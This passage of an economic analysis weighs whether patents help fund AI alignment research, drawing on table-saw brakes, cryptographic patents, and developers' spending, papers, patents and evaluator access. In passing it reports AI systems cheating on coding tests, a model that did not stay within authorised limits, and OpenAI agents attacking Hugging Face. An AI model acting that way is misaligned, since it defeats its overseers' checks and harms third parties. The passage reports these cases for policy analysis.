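Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) examines how safety research changes when buyers become worried, whereas the studies above concern ownership. In late 2009, newspapers reported that CT scanners, which build images of the body from X-rays, had given hospital patients far too much radiation. The paper compares patents and newly cleared products for radiation-based diagnostic devices with those for other medical devices, before and after the reports. After the reports, inventors developed more technology for reducing radiation risk, and companies brought more new products to market.

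Scanner makers could patent their inventions both before and after the accidents, so the new work came from a change in demand. This agrees with the bank example, in which a patent's value depended on how much the bank stood to lose. But the study cannot show whether patents were necessary, because every maker could get them. If rivals could have copied each new scanner at once, makers might have responded less to the same worries.

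The response also depended on features that many AI risks lack. The victims of a scanner accident are the hospital's own patients, who can sue it or go elsewhere. A hospital can also compare the radiation doses of two scanners before it buys one. AI developers face similar pressure over invented facts and other errors that customers notice, and a well-publicised failure could easily lead to more safety work. But buyers have no similar measure for comparing the risk of rare catastrophes, and most of the victims would not be customers.

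## Safety inventions sold under patent: table saws and cryptography

Hospitals could compare the radiation doses of two scanners before buying. The benefit of a safety brake for table saws was just as easy to see, but the large manufacturers turned the brake down when its owner asked for a royalty. This case and those of three patented methods in cryptography (the mathematics of protecting messages) show what can happen when someone charges for a safety method.

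### A saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. In the 1990s Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a way to stop the blade when it touches a person. The saw sends an electrical signal through the blade, and the touch of a finger changes the signal because the body conducts electricity. A brake then jams the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The user usually gets only a small cut. Each stop uses up a $95 brake cartridge and normally ruins the blade.

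Doctors and hospitals treated about 49,000 table saw blade injuries in the United States in 2017, according to *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023), a proposal by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). About 4,500 were amputations. The CPSC put the yearly cost of blade injuries at $3.97bn, including lost work and pain.

Gass and his partners formed a company, SawStop. In August 2000 they showed a prototype at a trade show and offered licences to the big manufacturers, but none signed. This account of the talks comes from the Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), a ruling in SawStop's later lawsuit. The judges had to assume at that stage that SawStop's allegations were true, so it is one party's version. SawStop asked for about 8% of the wholesale price. On a saw that wholesales for $300, that is $24,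 less than half of the $58 that SawStop later gave as the cost of adding the brake. Ryobi agreed to start at 3%, then stopped replying. Black & Decker offered 1% and wanted SawStop to take on various liabilities.

The manufacturers had doubts about the brake because it was untested in the market, did nothing about wood thrown back at the user, and might tempt people to drop other precautions. They also worried that if some companies adopted it, injured customers of the others could sue, arguing that their saws were needlessly dangerous. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers agreed in October 2001 that none of them would buy a licence, so that they could keep telling courts the brake was impractical. The same court later upheld a judgment for the manufacturers in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* because SawStop had sued too late, and no court decided whether the agreement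 existed.

The worry about lawsuits was reasonable. In the case that led to the First Circuit's *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011), a jury awarded $1.5m to a man injured by a Ryobi saw on a construction site, although it found him 35% at fault. He had cited SawStop's brake as a safer design. Liability raises what a single company will pay for a safety method, as it did for the bank with the chatbot. But when courts judge a product by what competitors sell, liability can also give every company in an industry a reason to hope that none of them adopts the method.

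### The inventor becomes a manufacturer

SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004. The CPSC's 2023 figures show how they compare with the rest of the market.

| Type of saw | Cheapest on the market | SawStop's prices | Treated injuries a year per 100,000 saws in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (portable) | $139 | $900–1,799 | 559 |
| Contractor | $599 | $1,999–2,398 | 951 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | $1,399 | $2,899–5,949 | 306 |

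Few people paid the higher price. The manufacturers' trade group estimated in 2012 that its members sold 80% of American table saws, and none of those saws had a brake, so SawStop's share was at most 20%. Emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no downward trend.

Bosch then developed a rival system, which used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table. The system left the blade undamaged, and each cartridge worked twice. CPSC staff tested both systems with an artificial finger. SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm into it, and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission in 2015. In January 2017 the trade commission found that Bosch had infringed two patents and banned imports of its saw.

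Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* describes safety systems by Altendorf and Felder, two makers of large professional saws, that work differently enough to avoid SawStop's patents. *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*, from the review site Pro Tool Reviews, argues that SawStop's lawsuits stopped almost every attempt at a rival system, which is now too strong. But Altendorf and Felder serve workshops with large budgets. Felder's new American model starts at $14,998, according to Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market*, so it is no substitute for a portable saw like Bosch's.

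The CPSC's injury rates give a rough idea of the harm caused by the import ban. Ten thousand bench saws cause about 56 treated injuries a year, or 560 over a ten-year life. For every 10,000 people who bought an ordinary saw because they couldn't buy Bosch's, we can therefore expect about 560 injuries, most of which a brake would have made minor. Customers who bought a SawStop instead lost some money but were still protected. Nobody knows how many customers made each choice.

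### The patent and the safety rule

Gass and his partners asked the CPSC in 2003 to make such protection compulsory. Twenty years later, the CPSC proposed that a saw should cut no more than 3.5 mm into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second. Manufacturers could use any design that passed this test. The CPSC estimated net benefits of $1.28bn to $2.32bn a year, although the cheapest bench saws would more than double in price and sales might fall by 17% to 50%. Its cost estimates exclude royalties, which it counted as transfers between companies.

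A compulsory standard raises demand for a safety method, but it also gives the owner more power over manufacturers, which must get a licence, invent their own method or leave the market. Opponents made this their main argument. In 2002 SawStop complained that nobody would buy a licence, but in 2024 companies claimed that it would not sell them one (Stuart 2024, *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*). SawStop's incentives had changed, because it now sold expensive saws that a licensed competitor could undercut, and it belonged to TTS, a large German tool company.

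On 28 February 2024, SawStop promised to give up one patent on the day the CPSC's table saw rule took effect. It said opponents had called this patent their key obstacle. Two CPSC commissioners, Feldman and Dziak, still believed that SawStop intended to act as a gatekeeper with its patents. They pointed out in May that SawStop had just sued Felder, whose system CPSC staff had named as a potential competitor (*Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, 2024).

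The patents also affected the timetable. A CPSC rule normally takes effect within 180 days, but the agency proposed to wait three years for table saws, partly because a single supplier dominated the technology. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, a commissioner who supported the rule objected that the wait meant another 150,000 injuries. Patents explain only part of the delay, because redesigning a saw takes one to three years anyway.

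The rule never took effect. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, recommended against it, and the National Consumers League protested that recommendation (Woodworking Network, *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*). Feldman, by then the CPSC's chairman, said the agency would no longer pursue rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition (Morrison Foerster, *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*). The agency dropped the proposal on 29 September 2025 and would have to publish a new one to revive the rule (CPSC, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025). Because SawStop's promise depended on the rule, the company never had to give up the patent.

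The rule had other opponents, including hobbyists who disliked the price, and it might have failed even if the brake had been free to copy. But because of the patents, opponents could make a respectable argument about monopoly. A patent owner that refuses licences may therefore weaken the case for regulation that would create demand for its method.

### Did the patent pay for the brake?

Licence fees did not pay for the invention, because the prototype existed by 2000 and no manufacturer signed a licence. The expectation of fees may have motivated the inventor, who as a patent lawyer would have known what to expect.

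The patents more plausibly helped SawStop become a manufacturer. Tooling cost the company about $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw, and a big competitor could have spent far more. But no big competitor sold anything similar for the first ten years. Companies that would not pay 8% for the brake may not have wanted to copy it even for free, since they would still have had to pay for the parts and redesign their saws. The patents clearly mattered once Bosch decided that customers would pay.

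Demand for brakes remained weak even though a saw mostly injures the person using it. The CPSC estimated that a brake on a bench saw costs $338 to $1,210 and prevents about $3,150 of harm over the saw's life, but most customers still bought saws without one. Employers who buy saws for their workers bear only part of the harm, and hobbyists may trust their own care. An AI developer has even less self-interest in licensing a method to prevent rare catastrophes.

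### RSA and the royalty-free alternative

Cryptography is closer to alignment research than table saws are, because its inventions are also mathematics run on computers. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invented RSA, a way for strangers to communicate privately. The recipient publishes the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone can use it to scramble a message, but reading the message requires knowing the primes. The method can also sign a document, proving who sent it.

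MIT obtained an American patent on the RSA encryption method in 1983 and licensed it to the inventors' company, RSA Data Security. The company negotiated fees with each commercial customer and offered a basic toolkit free for non-commercial use. The inventors had published the method before filing for the patent, so they could not patent it in most other countries.

Many engineers avoided the RSA patent fees by using other methods. In 1991 the US government proposed DSA, a royalty-free signature method. GnuPG, a free encryption program, left RSA out until the patent expired in September 2000.

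Unlike RSA, DSA needs a new secret random number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signer's private key. In 2008 the maintainers of Debian, a widely used operating system, discovered that a fault had made its random numbers predictable. They had to tell users to discard even sound DSA keys they had used to sign anything on an affected computer, though sound RSA keys were safe to keep. The RSA patent had helped push users towards a method that failed more easily, and some still relied on it eight years after the patent expired.

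### Schnorr signatures and OCB

Claus Schnorr, a German mathematician, patented a simpler signature in the United States in 1991. His method and DSA calculate the main part of a signature, s, as follows:

Schnorr: s = k + e × x

DSA: s = (h + r × x) ÷ k

Here x is the signer's private key, k is the single-use random number, and anyone checking the signature can work out e, h and r. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Schnorr's formula only adds and multiplies, so several people can combine their signatures into one fairly easily. DSA also divides by k, which makes combining signatures much harder and DSA's security harder to prove. Schnorr claimed that DSA infringed his patent, but others disputed this.

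DSA and a newer version of it became the standard choices while Schnorr's patent lasted. The patent had expired by 2010, and in 2011 cryptographers published Ed25519, a signature method built on Schnorr's formula that secure-connection software now commonly uses. Bitcoin, which had started with the newer version of DSA, added Schnorr signatures in 2021. Schnorr's better formula spread after the patent expired, but it took a decade or more to displace software already built around DSA.

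Patents did more lasting damage to OCB, an encryption method that Phillip Rogaway and colleagues published in 2001. OCB encrypts data and detects tampering in one pass, running the underlying cipher about once per block of data. The engineers designing Wi-Fi security considered it, but because of the patents they chose CCM, which needs about twice as many runs. IBM and another group of inventors also held patents on similar methods, so a licence from Rogaway might not have been enough.

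Other cryptographers then designed GCM to be fast and free of patents, and the US government made it a standard in 2007. Rogaway later offered free OCB licences for open-source software and for most non-military software, and by 2021 he had let his patents lapse. By then processor makers had built special instructions for GCM into their chips, and GCM protected most encrypted web traffic, so engineers no longer had much reason to switch to OCB.

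Patents probably did little to fund the original research on any of the three methods. Their inventors worked at universities, and public grants supported the work on RSA and OCB. In the ten-developer example, they would count as methods that somebody else funds, so a patent would only restrict their use. RSA Data Security may still have justified its fees by turning a formula into software that companies could buy, which a university would have been less likely to do.

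### A published method and a secret one

Patents did at least let everyone examine these methods. Cryptographers generally hold that a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this principle to 1883 and argue that the AI field could learn from it, since AI companies mostly hide how they train their models. They say that hiding a design makes attacks harder, but that a company relying on secrecy gains a false sense of security and loses the help of outsiders who would have found its mistakes.

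RSA Data Security sold RSA under patent but kept another cipher, RC4, as a trade secret from 1987. In 1994 someone anonymously posted the code for RC4 on the internet. Outside cryptographers found a series of weaknesses in it, and in 2015 the body that sets internet standards prohibited RC4 in web encryption. A developer that keeps a safety method secret runs the same risk of trusting something that others could have shown to be faulty, and a patent avoids that risk by making the method public.

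### What the histories cannot show

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the patents. Gass might never have built a prototype, or the manufacturers might have ignored a free brake just as they ignored the patented one. The estimate of 560 injuries per 10,000 saws depends on a guess about what Bosch's customers did next, and no data could show what they would have done in a market without SawStop.

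RSA offers a partial comparison because it was patented in the United States but free to use elsewhere. Programmers abroad wrote free software that used RSA while Americans needed permission. But the American government also restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000, which gave people another reason to write such software abroad. DSA's success also has a second explanation, as many cryptographers suspected that the government liked DSA because it could sign messages but not hide them.

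Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found essentially the same method as RSA even earlier, in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, so the public got no use from it. His discovery suggests that RSA could have been invented without the hope of patent royalties, but it doesn't show that anyone would have published it without that incentive.

Well-known cases are also unrepresentative. People remember SawStop and RSA for their disputes, and the three-point seat belt because its owner let others use it. Historians will find little record of a safety patent that its owner licensed quietly at a fair price, and none of an invention that nobody made for lack of a patent. The well-known cases are good evidence that an industry can refuse a cheap licence, for example, but poor evidence of how often that happens.

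### From saws and ciphers to safety methods

SawStop could enforce its patents because its competitor, Bosch, sold a physical product. Anyone could buy the saw, take it apart and compare it with the patents, and customs officers could stop further shipments. The owner of a patented training method has no comparable product to take apart if a competitor uses the method.

Patents on cryptography are also easier to enforce than patents on most alignment research would be. Two computers must use the same method to exchange an encrypted message, so the method has to appear in a public standard or at least in the connection itself. The need for a common standard also made engineers so wary of OCB, since one patent could have affected every device on a network. AI developers don't have to choose the same safety filter, so a patent owner would find it harder to hold up the whole industry, and developers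 who avoided the patent could switch to the better method individually once the patent expired.

But developers who wait for a safety method's patent to expire may find that the method is no longer useful. RSA was still in use worldwide when its patent expired 17 years after the grant, and Schnorr's formula was still worth adopting after 20 years. A safety method that stays useful for only four years would be obsolete long before its patent expired.

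## What AI developers now fund, publish and patent

In the ten-developer example, a patent on the $60m method was the better policy only if the chance that someone would fund the research without a patent was below about 65%. Developers' current practice is the best guide to that chance, because they already pay for alignment research and own few patents on the results.

### Staff, money and papers

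No developer appears to publish its total spending on alignment. The newest partial figure comes from Anthropic. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to examine its safety work from inside the company.

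For Anthropic that is at least $200m a year. The company took in $16.3bn and spent $8.95bn on computing in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. At that pace, the pledge is about 0.6% of revenue and 1.1% of computing spending. The true share could be several times higher, since the pledge is a minimum and may not cover the salaries and computing of Anthropic's own alignment teams.

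Estimates of how many people work on AI safety vary widely. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, across all kinds of organisation. Tom's Guide cites a film that gives a figure below 200, so the total depends heavily on who is counted. Even if each of the 600 cost $1m a year, including computing, the field would cost about a thirtieth of what Anthropic alone was spending on computing in 2026.

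Published papers give a better idea of what companies work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI that five large developers and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the developers' 2,540 papers, 383 (15%) were about safety or reliability, compared with 795 (12%) of the universities' 6,899. This broad category includes work on bias, and an AI model did much of the sorting. Other researchers cited the safety papers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than those of any of the six universities. Each citation is a small sign of spillover, because it suggests that somebody else used work that a developer had paid for.

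*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorts a narrower set of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of people's feedback in training | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model (interpretability) | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
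| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, for testing safety methods | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Restraining models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Nobody appears to have repeated either count for papers published since March 2025, and the rows in the bottom half of the table probably have a few more papers now. Anthropic, for example, has since published work on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

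### Why developers pay

The most active research area, making better use of human feedback, also improves products most directly. It makes offensive answers rarer, which protects the developer's reputation with customers and the researchers it hopes to hire. Regulation plays a larger role in interpretability research, since several governments have considered rules that would require companies to explain decisions they make with AI.

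*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* predicts that developers will gain little new incentive to study interactions between AI systems, build deliberately misaligned test models or design systems that are safe from the start. It suggests that governments, donors and academics might have to pay for this work. An exclusive right would probably not help much, because a developer with little incentive to do the work would also have little incentive to license the result.

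Misalignment can also keep a product off the market. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to the Indian Express, although security is not quite the same as alignment.

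Neither company seems to have put a figure on the lost sales, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Its revenue averaged about $2.7bn a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model would have raised sales by 5%, each month of delay would cost about $136m in revenue, or about $61m after deducting computing costs at their share of revenue in that period. A month's delay would cost about as much as the $60m method.

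A developer in that position does not need licence fees to justify the research. In the ten-developer example, if the inventor's own use of the method were worth $20m a year instead of $10m, the inventor could justify spending up to $63m. It would therefore develop the $60m method without a patent, and its rivals could copy the method for free.

This incentive is weaker for methods that detect misalignment. A developer that pays for a better test may find faults that delay its own product, which would not have happened if the faults had gone undetected. The developer gains if the test prevents an accident, but that gain is uncertain and comes later, while the delay is immediate.

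Large developers do have reason to fear accidents. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Unlike the $5bn company considered earlier, it could therefore pay for a $100bn catastrophe in full. But a court would first have to trace the harm to Anthropic's model, and smaller developers could still ignore most of the risk.

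According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and what the company would spend to reduce it, and Anthropic will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does the same. A company selling shares has reasons to sound ordinary, so the wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. But Gan's model does predict that developers in a race will refuse to slow down alone.

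### What developers publish

Developers openly publish a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a method the company uses in training models to be helpful without causing harm. Staff write simple statements about what a good or bad answer contains, and an automatic check scores each answer against them. If the company changes its safety policy, it can rewrite the statements instead of collecting new ratings from people. OpenAI had been using the method since the launch of GPT-4, more than a year before it published this description.

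Some methods are so simple that a head start is about the only advantage their inventor could expect. One example is inoculation prompting, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. If a model's training examples include cheating, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem, the model may learn to misbehave more generally. The researchers added an instruction to cheat to those examples, and the trained model then behaved better when it wasn't given that instruction. It seems to have learned to cheat on request instead of by habit. A rival can use this idea after reading one sentence about it. Secrecy would protect it poorly because any employee could take the idea elsewhere, and a patent would be hard to enforce because rivals would use the method only in private training data.

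Another project on the blog tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on more than 300,000 questions involving conflicts between values. The researchers found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the companies' written rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic published the results, so its rivals can use them to fix their own rules.

A developer loses little by publishing a method that gives it no commercial lead, and publishing helps it hire, since researchers like to publish. A developer may even gain when its rivals become safer, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them.

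### What they keep back

Developers are less open about how they want their models to behave. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) compared what they had made public by July 2025. OpenAI had published a rule book of about 28,000 words, while Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek had published nothing comparable. Anthropic had published a constitution, a list of principles for its models, without specifying what a model should do when they conflict. Anthropic replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026.

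OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in text hidden from users, and a second, cheaper model writes a summary for them. OpenAI has applied for a patent on this arrangement, according to the patent consultancy PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026). The hidden text may reveal why a model broke a rule, so researchers outside the company would like to read it, as would rivals, who could train their own models on it.

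*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that some research makes a model both safer and more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor. The most commercially valuable alignment work is therefore likely to be the least visible, and paper counts will understate how much of it developers fund.

Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the developers' papers dealt with risks such as persuasion, misinformation, invented facts, and errors in medical or financial use. They argue that developers have an incentive to play down problems in products they already sell, and that outsiders cannot fill the gap because they lack data on how people use the models. Stronger exclusive rights would not change this incentive, because a finding that a company's own product is harmful gives the company nothing to sell.

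### The dispute over outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. The following month, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time.

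Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

The same piece of information can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model cheats because of how its developer rewards it in training. Publishing the finding would help the public judge the risk, but it would also reveal to rivals how the developer trains its models.

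A similar conflict arose after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risk, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but needed six. They received a more complete set of the agents' records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then removed non-public information from their report. The groups said that, apart from this, OpenAI's feedback had not led them to omit anything important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worded and cut the report with the fear that they might discourage developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

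By mid-October Anthropic had given METR more generous terms. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers get less access and need approval to publish.

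Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models even from METR. Alignment methods are not on the reported list of withheld information, so Anthropic may consider its architecture a more valuable secret than its safety techniques.

A patent would remove part of the conflict, since a developer could describe a patented training method to anyone and still forbid rivals to use it. But evaluators also need records of what went wrong, which a patent does not make public. Restricting evaluators to one developer at a time could also slow the spread of solutions, because an evaluator who had worked at two developers would be well placed to notice that one had solved a problem the other still had.

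### Patents on safety methods

New patent families in generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to more than 37,000 in 2025, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A patent family is a group of filings that cover one invention, often in several countries. Inventors based in China accounted for more than 43,000 of the 56,000 families published in 2024 and 2025. The largest holder is SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. WIPO's summary breaks the total down by owner, country, type of model and kind of data, but has no figure for safety. Nobody appears to have counted the patents on alignment methods.

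Google files far more AI patent applications than the other leading developers of language models. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports that the data company IFI Claims counted 671 American AI patent applications from Google in 2025, 27 from OpenAI, 7 from Anthropic and none from xAI or DeepSeek. IFI Claims said that some companies file only a few patents for defence, or rely more on trade secrets.

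PatentVest read all 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and gained the rest by acquiring two other companies. PatentVest reported none on model architecture, the early stages of training or alignment. OpenAI mostly patents features that competitors can see, such as the way ChatGPT edits a document, and keeps secret what happens on its own computers, where patents are hard to enforce. It published its early work on training with people's feedback without patenting it, so nobody can now patent the same method, though they can still patent improvements.

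The finding of no alignment patents is too strong if alignment research includes filters and checks on what a model does. One OpenAI patent application covers a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. Another covers software that lets a model operate a computer, and includes a check that reads the model's description of its next step and blocks the step if it looks dangerous. A search by title would miss the second filing, because its title refers only to an "overlay application".

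Programmers who build on OpenAI's models can use the classifier free, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, and the company released the data it used to evaluate the system. *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) explains how OpenAI's researchers defined the categories, wrote instructions for labelling examples and searched for rare kinds of harmful text. OpenAI has published the method, offers it as a free service and has applied to patent it. Because OpenAI does not charge for the service, the application is probably meant to defend against rivals' lawsuits or to keep open the option of charging later.

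Some of the 18 patent families listed in GreyB's *Anthropic patents* have titles that concern safety, including methods for detecting attacks on a model, training a question-answering system to resist attacks, and reducing statistical bias. Anthropic almost certainly bought these, since PatentVest found that it had originally filed only one family, on software that operates a computer, and that patent records name IBM on the oldest. Whatever Anthropic paid for them rewarded research that others had done years before. Patents can fund research through such sales, though a company that buys old patents for defence may have no use for the methods.

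Google DeepMind is harder to assess because patent offices have no heading for alignment. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists 418 patent records under technical headings such as learning methods and network architecture, and a method that preserves a model's safe behaviour through later training would be classified like any other learning method. PatSnap's *RLHF for AI Agents* (2025) covers training on human feedback, the best-known alignment method. In its small dataset, the largest holder was, oddly, the Royal Bank of Canada, with at least eight filings, against three for Google and two for DeepMind.

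It is too early to tell whether making patents easier to get has changed what developers do. The US patent office relaxed its approach to machine learning in late 2025, but it normally keeps applications secret for about 18 months, so most of the filings responding to the change will not appear until 2027. MLex reports that members of the Shared AI License Foundation license their foundation model patents to one another, so some owners may not plan to charge anyway.

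### Companies that sell safety

In the ten-developer example, a company that trained no models depended on a patent for its income. The safety companies whose income is easiest to trace earn it in other ways. AE Studio, a software company, builds products for clients and reinvests some of the proceeds in alignment research. With Anthropic, it developed a way to train a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, sits in separate modules that a developer can remove before release. AE Studio (2026) reported in a press release that one model trained this way did as well as several models trained separately from scratch.

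Developers that release open-weight models are an obvious market for this method, since anyone who downloads such a model can strip out its safety training. But AE Studio and Anthropic published their findings in full, and AE Studio announced no patent or licence fee. Instead, AE Studio gained publicity when Amodei cited the work in an essay on open-weight models, and it built its press release around the citation. AE Studio sells its programmers' time, so the publicity may be worth more to it than royalties.

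Investors have also put money into safety companies. Goodfire, which makes tools for looking inside models, raised $50m in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Goodfire had already published much of its research, so the investors were presumably paying more for its team and future products than for exclusive control of a method.

Evaluation is another business that needs no exclusive right. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and is discussing pilot projects with non-profit groups that would use their own money. The drawback is that the buyer is also the company being evaluated. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group before the evaluation deal, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

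Patents might still attract companies that cannot fund themselves through services or publicity. Taylor's survey of investors is the best evidence for this. The safety companies described here do not contradict it, because they found other funding.

### When AI systems do the research

Developers also hope to make research cheaper by having AI systems do more of it. Anthropic has been working on AI systems that carry out alignment research, and thezvi reads its prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan. If such systems halved the cost of research, the $60m method would cost $30m. In the ten-developer example, the inventor's own use of the method is worth $32m, which would cover that cost, so the patent would only restrict other users.

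But cheaper research also makes more ambitious methods affordable. A method that costs $150m today is too expensive even with a patent. If its cost halved to $75m, it would be worth developing with a patent, but not for the inventor's own use alone. The methods that need a patent today are those that cost between $32m and $111m. If costs halved, they would be the ones that now cost between $63m and $222m. Nobody knows how many useful methods fall in the higher range, so it is unclear whether that group is larger or smaller.

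AI systems could also make copying cheaper. A rival's agents could reproduce a published method faster, or try one approach after another until they found what a competitor had kept secret. This would shorten the inventor's head start and make secrecy less effective, which would strengthen the case for patents.

The savings may also be smaller than the staff hours suggest. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing whether people or AI design them. Someone also has to check an automated researcher's results, and that is hardest to delegate to AI when the question is whether the AI can be trusted.

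## Patenting a safety method and licensing it free

Developers that publish safety methods mostly do so without patenting them. They could instead patent a method and offer a free licence, which lets everyone use it without payment but may carry other conditions. Some patent owners make a patent pledge, a public promise not to enforce their patents or to enforce them only in defence. Others sign a cross-licence, an agreement to license their patents to one another.

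A patent costs money, so an owner that means to exclude nobody needs some other reason to want one.

### What a patent adds to publication

Publishing a method, as OpenAI did with its early work on training models with human feedback, stops others from validly patenting it. But examiners have limited time and may search earlier patents more thoroughly than conference papers or blog posts. Filing a patent application puts the method where examiners are most likely to look.

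Suppose that in the ten-developer example an outside company wrongly obtained a patent on a method that everyone had been using for free. If it charged $5m a year, four developers would stop using the method, and society would lose about $95m over four years. Filing a defensive patent in several countries might cost $200,000, which would be worthwhile for society if it cut the chance of such a mistake by at least about a fifth of a percentage point. The inventor would count only the $16m it would pay in fees, so it would want a cut of at least about 1.3 points. Keeping the patent afterwards would cost little. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, list American upkeep fees that total $12,600 for a large company over a patent's life.

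A patent also gives the inventor a say in how others use the method, which publication alone does not. The owner can attach conditions to the license, such as a test that users must pass or a duty to share improvements, and can sue anyone who breaks them.

A patent is also useful against lawsuits, because its owner can sue back. A senior Google patent lawyer called this "mutually assured destruction" in 2013, and Google and DeepMind later said they held their AI patents defensively. When Google paid $12bn for the phone maker Motorola in 2011, market analysts thought it mainly wanted the patents. The threat of a countersuit does not work against companies that buy patents only to sue over them, because they have no products that could infringe.

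### What replaces the fees

An inventor who licenses a patent for free gives up the income that made patenting seem like a way to fund research. The inventor of the $60m method earns $32m from using it and must find the other $28m elsewhere, or about $8.8m a year for four years.

Calvin and Leung describe how companies profit from giving AI work away. Apple found it harder to recruit machine-learning researchers because of its secrecy, so in 2017 it started a journal for their findings. Google hoped that programmers who learned its free TensorFlow software would rent Google's computers to run it. Google's cloud business took in $4bn in 2018. $8.8m is about 0.2% of that, though only the profit on extra sales could pay for research.

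But these gains come from sharing the method, so a company would get them equally by publishing it without a patent. The patent adds only protection against lawsuits and the value of its license conditions. If a patent dispute costs a developer $10m, and owning the patent cuts the yearly chance of one from 20% to 10%, the patent saves $1m a year on average, or $3.2m over four years. That is about a ninth of the missing $28m.

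A partly free licence would keep more of the incentive. The inventor could let the four developers that refuse to pay $5m a year use the method free and charge the other five as before. It would still collect $25m a year, and all ten developers would use the method. As with any separate pricing, the difficulty is telling the two groups apart. An owner can also tie free use to buying something else, as Microsoft did in 2019 when it offered its cloud customers access to many of its patents.

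### Seat belts and insulin

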